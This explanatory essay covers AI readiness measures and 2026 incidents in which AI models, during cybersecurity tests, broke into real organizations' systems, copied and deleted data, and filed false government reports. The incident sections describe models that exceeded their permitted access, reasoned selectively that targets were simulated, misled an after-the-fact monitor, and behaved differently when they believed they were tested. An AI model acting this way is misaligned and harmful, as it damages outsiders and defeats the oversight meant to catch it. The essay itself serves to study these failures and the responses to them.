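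An average of scores for different safeguards would mean little, because strong protection against biological misuse doesn't compensate for a model that sabotages its developer's research. A score for filters also goes out of date quickly, because attackers adapt. If testers needed 200 hours to find a jailbreak and then one appeared on a public forum, the next attacker would need minutes. Separate scores for separate safeguards are useful, but a company has to keep measuring them after release.

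Anthropic's current policy favors a reasoned case over fixed levels. The developer can explain which ability it fears, who might exploit it, what stands in the way and what would happen if that failed. The evidence can also change with the model, from the model's inability at first to safeguards later, which no fixed formula would allow. Critics can challenge a particular step, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but questioned whether the models were still below the threshold.

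But a company that writes well can make a weak case look strong, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's. It helps to include numbers in the argument. If a company claims that a filter is hard to defeat, its case should include the number of testers, the hours they spent, and the result that would make the company withdraw the model. A case with these details seems the best of the three bases for a release decision, provided someone other than its author judges it.

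Anthropic's policy likewise recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has been less specific. According to The Rupture Brief, the essay by Altman and Brockman names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators who work inside the companies.

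## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems: harm before deployment

A release decision can only prevent harm that would come after release. In 2026, several AI developers learned that their models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

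### Four incidents at Anthropic

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. Developers use these exercises to learn how much a model could help an attacker. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had built all the exercises involved. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts on its released models, to measure what the models could do by themselves.

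Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began its review two days later, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and found three incidents the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organizations it had reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

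| Model | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Entered third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Treated the systems as part of the exercise; tried seven more times to abort |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
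| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Maintained that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's systems | First concluded that the internet was a replica; later recognized its mistake and stopped |

The first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, someone who checked 1,000 runs would have had a 4 percent chance of finding such a run. Each run in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which was long enough for a person to step in, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such records, and only afterwards. People nearby usually report it when a driverless car hits someone, but here the developer had to find the harm in its own files.

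### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It argued that the models had received false information about their surroundings, and that the newest of the three had stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. The company cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better.

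On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, acknowledging that it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning about what they believed. Its researchers had since replayed the runs from chosen points, sometimes changing the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that it had no permission. The newest model's decision to stop had probably been lucky, because it backed off in only about 5.5 percent of replays from that moment.

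Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models read the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company calls the incidents serious but found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to the records and employees.

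Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse when it weighed usefulness against safety and chose the more usable of two versions. The first version was trained on some tasks that had no legitimate solution, and was rewarded on them only if it accepted failure. The second did not get this training, which the company suspected of making models lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable. It scored slightly lower on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers this a mistake. A readiness measure based on usefulness would have favored the same version, and the safety tests were not precise enough to rule it out.

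### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error like the one at Anthropic. Meta blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a full account.

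Google's case became public on 18 September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, which confirmed that the cause was the same as in the earlier cases. Google learned of the incidents in late July but did not think they required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries.

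Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said the incidents had caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment. Google's model stopped each time after determining that the company was real, which is better behavior than Anthropic saw from Mythos 5. But Anthropic had also been reassured when a model stopped, until replays showed that the same model usually carried on. Three stops are more encouraging than one, but replaying the Gemini runs would give much better evidence of how the model tends to behave.

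### A boundary that did not hold

Measuring the Claude models' capability was itself a kind of deployment, because the boundary between the exercise and the outside world consisted of a network setting and a false sentence in the prompt. A fusion experiment, by contrast, takes place inside a sealed vessel, and moving the boundary of its gain calculation from the plasma to the wall plug changes the arithmetic without moving the plasma.

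Testing was riskier than an ordinary release in one respect, because the filters were off. Anthropic later ran the cybersecurity filters from Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, on the records of the first three incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three. The finished product, with its filters on, could have had an excellent readiness score, but that score would not have measured the danger of testing the model without them.

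A plasma also meets the last of the five conditions in the first section, because it does not react to being measured. AI models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they recognize a test, and it found that its own models acted more harmfully when they believed they were in a simulation. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use, and no one knows how much to correct for this.

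Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the situation as a simulation to compare its models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had reasoned, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behavior. The results are good evidence that Mythos 5 was worse than the newer models, but they do not show how often any of them would attack a real company.

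### Internal use as deployment without release

Developers use new models in their own research before any public release. An agent that writes code or manages experiments inside a company is already deployed, because it does real work with real access, even if the company has not decided whether to release it. For some models, the company may never make that decision. One of the four incidents involved an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, and a safety check at release would not have covered the internal model.

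Harm can start even earlier, while a developer is still training a model. Willison (2026), a programmer who has collected reports of these incidents on his blog, quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as confirming unauthorized activity by OpenAI's agents on its sites. The agents had edited pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison's best guess is that they were being trained for research tasks. OpenAI's chief strategy officer has since said the company has added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model accesses the internet in ways it should not.

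Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now requires before and during tests. Testers must confirm that the environment is sealed and the exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way around it. The prompt must state what the model may and may not touch. It should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is none. A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area. Anthropic applies these rules to itself and to outside organizations that test unreleased models with weakened filters.

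For everyday internal use, Anthropic runs its most autonomous agents in isolated environments or behind filters that block dangerous actions. Automated reviewers check changes to the company's infrastructure code, and other monitors examine most internal agent activity afterwards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

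The Mythos 5 incident showed that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reviews its actions afterwards. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic says the monitors it has since built to block actions during a run catch this behavior reliably.

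In the November essay that announced the release pause, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making models more capable). The wait gives testers time to find problems before a model helps build its successor. It would not have prevented the four incidents, because they happened during tests and not during capabilities research. Two weeks is also short compared with how long the incidents went unnoticed, which was about three months for the earliest of the first three and about seven months for the one from January. The delay will help only if someone examines the model closely during that time.

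### Can ordinary security fix the problem?

Another reading is that these incidents mainly reveal careless network settings and little about AI. Irregular, the testing company, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a company name for one exercise without noticing that it matched a real web address, and that internet access was on by mistake. The real site lacked common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily. Irregular counts fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (a sandbox is an isolated computing environment).

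McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, agrees that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security products, but the argument is well supported. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The number of companies involved makes the problem look more widespread than it was, because Anthropic, Meta and Google were all using the same testing firm. METR (2026) found no evidence in a first scan of its own evaluations that any agent had hacked a third party.

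The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests, mostly with Mythos 5. Across 122 attempts at two exercises, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people. These actions failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. The rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because the institute also counted failed attacks. But it suggests such behavior is not especially rare when a model has an open connection and a hard task. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the model escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so a correct configuration was not enough to contain it.

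Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A developer may therefore have to choose between a safer, sealed test and a more informative one with internet access. A fusion laboratory measuring its scientific gain does not face this choice. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind today, but that this may change as models become stronger.

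Some politicians want federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asks for such rules and calls misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, this time involving government systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its tests had filed 20 visa applications on a US government website and sent a made-up homicide report to the authorities in Philadelphia. The applications were incomplete and officials did not process them. One was filed in May and the other 19 in August, after Anthropic had published its first findings and promised tighter controls. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White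 House then moved to require AI companies to report such incidents. Anthropic had published its first findings within a week of discovering them, while Google did not disclose its own for almost two months. Mandatory reporting would leave less to each company's discretion.

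## General readiness scores proposed for AI

The measures described so far, such as hours saved for software agents or injury crashes for cars, each apply to one field. Some researchers have proposed general readiness scores that could apply to almost any AI system. Many of these scores are based on a scale that NASA invented for spacecraft.

### From spacecraft to machine learning

According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin devised a seven-level scale in 1974 to describe how far a technology had come from idea to use. The agency published a nine-level version in 1995, and the US Department of Defense has required technology readiness levels in its new procurement programs since 2001, as *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports. A technology's level depends on what engineers have shown to work, and in what setting. NASA's *Technology Readiness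 Levels (TRLs)* lists the written evidence a team needs before it can leave each level. A higher level means stronger evidence that the technology works in its intended setting, not necessarily better performance.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale for software that learns from data. It adds a level 0 for pure theory and a review at the end of every level, with reviewers from outside the research team joining as the work nears deployment.

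| Level | NASA | Lavin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Ideas and mathematics |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Application proposed | Tests on simulated data or public benchmarks |
| 3 | Key function proved by analysis or experiment | Code sound enough for a prototype |
| 4 | Component works in a laboratory | Proof of concept on real data from the intended use |
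| 5 | Component works in a relevant environment | Handoff from research to product development |
| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | Product-quality code, robustness tests, legal compliance |
| 7 | Prototype works in the operational environment | Integration with existing systems |
| 8 | Finished system passes its tests | Final trials, then a decision whether to deploy |
| 9 | System proven in real missions | Deployment with continuous monitoring |

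Public benchmarks appear at level 2, so even a record score leaves most of the scale still to climb.

One of the paper's examples began at level 0 with the mathematics of curved spaces. The researchers found that a certain kind of space sorts unlabeled images into a hierarchy. At level 2, they tested this on artificial images, and unusual ones stood out. At levels 3 to 5, they chose to use it to find defects in metal surfaces and cancer in images of brain tissue. Reviews at this stage established that users would need to see how confident the system was and that an expert had to stay involved.

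The brain-tissue tool is rated level 4 on a sample record card, although it was more than 97 percent accurate on the five main brain cancers. According to the card, changing the imaging equipment would mean retraining the whole model, and nobody had validated the tool for other diseases. The medical version went back for more research before a pharmaceutical company took over its integration. The factory version reached level 9, but the balance between false alarms and missed defects varied between sites, so the team added a check for this to its routine tests. These accounts come from the framework's creators, who did not compare their projects with similar ones that did not use it.

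### What the levels leave out

The levels are ordinal, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On characterization of technology readiness level coefficients for design*, warn that arithmetic on such numbers gives incorrect results. For example, a system with two parts at level 9 and one at level 3 has an average of 7, the level of a working prototype in the field, even though one essential part has never been tested outside the laboratory.

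Lavin and colleagues avoid this by giving a system the level of its lowest part. That rule is safer but can make a system seem less ready than it is. An engineering manager at the oil company BP told Olechowski and colleagues that a few valves that hadn't been tested undersea had put a whole blowout preventer, a device that seals an oil well, at level 3. A quick test in a pressure chamber would have raised the valves to level 5, but the level doesn't show how much work remains.

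A technology's level can also fall. Under NASA's guidance, a proven unit can drop from 9 to 5 when engineers put it into a different configuration. Lavin and colleagues send a deployed system back to level 7 or earlier whenever anyone changes one of its components. This is sensible but hard to apply to language models, which developers may update every few weeks. A change of use matters as much as a change to the system. A GPT-4o tool that had reached level 9 with Kenyan clinicians would have to start much lower if its maker offered it to patients diagnosing themselves.

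People also disagree about which level a technology has reached. A manager at the machinery company John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that whoever favors a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else."

A mature system can be unsafe. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) describes a national-security framework by Browne and colleagues that limits a system's score unless it meets minimum standards in alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data. Some commercial systems at level 9 on the ordinary readiness scale score only 1 under this framework.

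### A scale that an AI panel applies

Researchers are still revising the scale. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) applies it to the written instructions that people give language models. Vasquez and colleagues merged three earlier frameworks, including Lavin's, into one nine-level scale, and built a panel of language models to assign the level from a written description. One model judges how realistic the testing was and proposes a level. Six others look for admitted weaknesses in the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, legal rights to the data, expert knowledge and the choice of algorithm. Each weakness sets a cap of 6 or 4, and

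level = lowest of (proposed level, six caps, regulatory cap)

The regulatory cap limits a system's score to 7 if the system is in a regulated field and has no stated certification. A system tested in daily use (level 9) gets a 4 if its developers admit that their right to the data is unclear.

The study applied four combinations of scale and method to ten graduate theses. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes, received a 4, a 7, a 5 and a 4. The average for all ten ranged from 4.5 to 6.2 depending on the combination, though these levels are ordinal numbers, which don't support averaging. Nobody knows which results were right, because no human experts had rated the theses.

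The panel also does not penalize omissions, so a developer loses levels for admitting that a dataset is unbalanced but not for leaving this out. That may do little harm when the authors are students with nothing to gain, but a company whose sales depended on the level would soon learn what to omit. The score would then fail the condition of no reaction to being measured.

### When a benchmark settles a decision

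*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) defines a benchmark as complete for a decision if any two candidates with the same results always call for the same decision. This criterion tests whether the benchmark contains enough information for that decision, rather than assigning a readiness level. For example, if two chatbots give identical answers on a medical exam but patients do well with one and badly with the other, the exam is incomplete for deciding whether to offer a chatbot to patients. Further analysis of the exam answers can't distinguish the two chatbots, so the decision requires a different measurement.

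Scientific gain alone is also incomplete by this test, but together with a plant's two efficiencies it is enough to determine whether the plant can power its own heating. The Oxford chatbot trial produced no comparable factor.

The paper's abstract reports that coverage fell from 94.98 to 10.07 percent in a simulation, not in any AI system in use. Mansouri and Arai created artificial candidates described by eight dimensions and a benchmark whose four measurements captured only three of those dimensions. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a range around each prediction, and set the ranges to contain about 95 percent of true benchmark results. The ranges contained 94.98 percent of them.

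The researchers next applied ranges of the same width to a second quantity, which represented deployment performance and depended partly on dimensions the benchmark did not measure. Only 10.07 percent of its true values fell within the ranges. When the researchers set the ranges from deployment results instead, coverage returned to 94.42 percent. The drop shows that a guarantee about one quantity need not hold for another. Its size depends on how much of the second quantity the researchers left out of the benchmark, so it isn't an estimate of how misleading real AI benchmarks are.

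A more accurate benchmark would not solve the problem, because in this model

largest possible error = δ + R × g

Here δ is the error in predicting benchmark results, g is the strength of the part of deployment performance that the benchmark can't detect, and R is how much candidates may differ in that part. Suppose a system needs a score of 0.5 in deployment, the benchmark predicts 0.6, and δ is 0. If R is 0.5 and g is 0.1, the true value lies between 0.55 and 0.65, so the system passes. If g is 0.4, the range is 0.4 to 0.8, and the benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the system passes. In the simulation, a perfect benchmark was enough to decide every case when g was 0, but only 45.4 percent of cases when g was 1.

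Mansouri and Arai also used real data, mostly from chemistry and materials science and none of it from language models. In one test, they used seven laboratory results to predict whether a chemical would set off a particular stress response in cells. For 97.9 percent of the patterns of results, some chemicals with that pattern set off the response and others did not. Even so, predicting the majority outcome for each pattern was wrong for only 1.19 percent of chemicals, because few of them set off the response at all.

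That error fell to 0.027 percent with a rule that decides the clear cases and sends the rest for a direct test of the response. The rule decided only 0.66 percent of cases by itself, so almost all the improvement came from the direct tests. By the paper's calculation, this was worthwhile only if a direct test cost less than about 1.2 percent of what a wrong decision would cost. For a materials dataset where the benchmark was wrong 20.3 percent of the time, the limit was 20.7 percent. An AI developer could make the same calculation before paying for a trial with real users, if it could estimate the cost of a wrong release.

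### Whether a safety score adds information

A second score is of little use if it mostly repeats the first. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They also ranked the models on each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings.

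| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
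| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half the safety benchmarks correlated with capability that strongly or nearly so. A developer could raise its scores on these safety benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

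The researchers consider the weapons benchmark safe from this abuse because a developer can't improve a model's score just by making it more capable. But a correlation of −0.88 is as strong as one of 0.88, so among models without special safeguards, the benchmark adds little information beyond the capability score. It becomes informative once a developer tries to remove the dangerous knowledge, because the score can then rise while capability stays the same. The benchmark is also an example of how the no-reversal condition can fail, since the more capable models did worse on it.

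How closely a measure tracks accuracy depends on its formula as much as on what it measures. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The other measure, which compares only confidence and success rate, had a correlation of 0.20. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second measure gives both a perfect 0. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because the first model is more accurate.

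These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, from tiny ones to some of the largest then available for download. Across that range, differences in capability can largely determine almost any ranking. Today's leading models are closer in ability, so the same benchmarks might better separate the safer ones from the less safe. A close correlation with capability also doesn't show that a property is unimportant. A model that states fewer falsehoods is better for its users even if the improvement came from its size.

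### No unit for capability

Even if a readiness score adds information, dividing it by a capability score, or converting one into the other as fusion researchers do, would require scales with a true zero and equal steps. Watts have both, but no measure of AI capability is known to have both. A model that scores 20 percent on a benchmark is not twice as capable as one that scores 10 percent, and going from 90 to 95 percent may be harder than going from 40 to 60.

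Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same weakness. GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale. Even the relative sizes of the differences between index scores depend on an assumption about how benchmark scores rise with ability.

The ratio of readiness to capability depends on where the capability index starts. In an invented example, model A has a readiness score of 60 and a capability index of 150, and model B has 66 and 160. The ratio is 0.40 for A and 0.41 for B, so B looks better. If the index had started 100 points lower, the same models would have capability figures of 50 and 60, the ratios would be 1.2 and 1.1, and A would look better.

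Time horizons have this problem too, even though hours have a true zero. METR's revised figures give a 50 percent horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability, that update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress combined. Counted in doublings, it added about 1.3, which sounds more reasonable, but METR's data can't show which count is right. Hours work well in the effort gain for software agents because that ratio compares time spent with time saved and doesn't measure capability.

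Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose using the differences between people as a unit. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, want to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they calculate

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. The jaggedness index limits each z to between -3 and 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate, and then takes the standard deviation of the model's z values across all tasks. A model with the same z on every task scores 0, whether it is above or below people.

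Their worked example has only two tasks, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above average on the contest and 0.47 above on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.91. They interpret the lower index to mean that the model's abilities had become more even.

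Part of that change may come from the tests. The contest has a maximum score of 15, which corresponds to a z of 2.5, so the newer model's mathematics score had almost no room left to improve, while its puzzle score could still rise. The two human averages also describe different groups, since people who enter a mathematics contest are much better at mathematics than most adults. The cutoff is partly arbitrary, as the authors acknowledge. Lowering it from 3 to 2 would reduce the newer model's index to 0.77.

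A low index would not mean that a model was ready. Morris and colleagues suggest that an uneven model might cause accidents because it combines great skill with little common sense, while an even one might be better able to carry out dangerous plans without human help. They see more value in the full profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses, which would let users and policymakers compare models that developers now describe inconsistently.

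### The case for a rough score

Defenders of readiness levels can accept most of these criticisms. Many decisions only require knowing which of two levels is higher. A buyer who requires at least level 7 doesn't need to know how much better 7 is than 6. A senior technologist at NASA calls the scale "a useful, commonly understood method" for explaining to partners how mature a technology is. The US Government Accountability Office's *Appendix VIII* notes that government agencies commonly use the scale, though some organizations have tailored the definitions to their own products.

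Some evidence suggests that following the readiness levels helps. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defense programs. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 before system development began finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by an average of 32 percent and schedules slipped by 20 months. The comparison can't prove that the levels were responsible, since programs with mature technology may have had easier jobs. Another study they cite found no significant link between formal readiness assessments and program performance. The benefit probably comes from waiting until the technology works, so a level helps only if it persuades someone to wait.

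For AI, a minimum level could serve a similar purpose if it applied to a named version and use and was assigned by someone other than the seller. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) recommends a more detailed version of this for companies that want to automate data work. It advises them to write tests from their own tasks, run each model several times, and compare reliability, speed, memory use and kinds of failure as well as the success rate. It treats even a benchmark built this way as one input to the decision, and still recommends that a person review the results before deployment.
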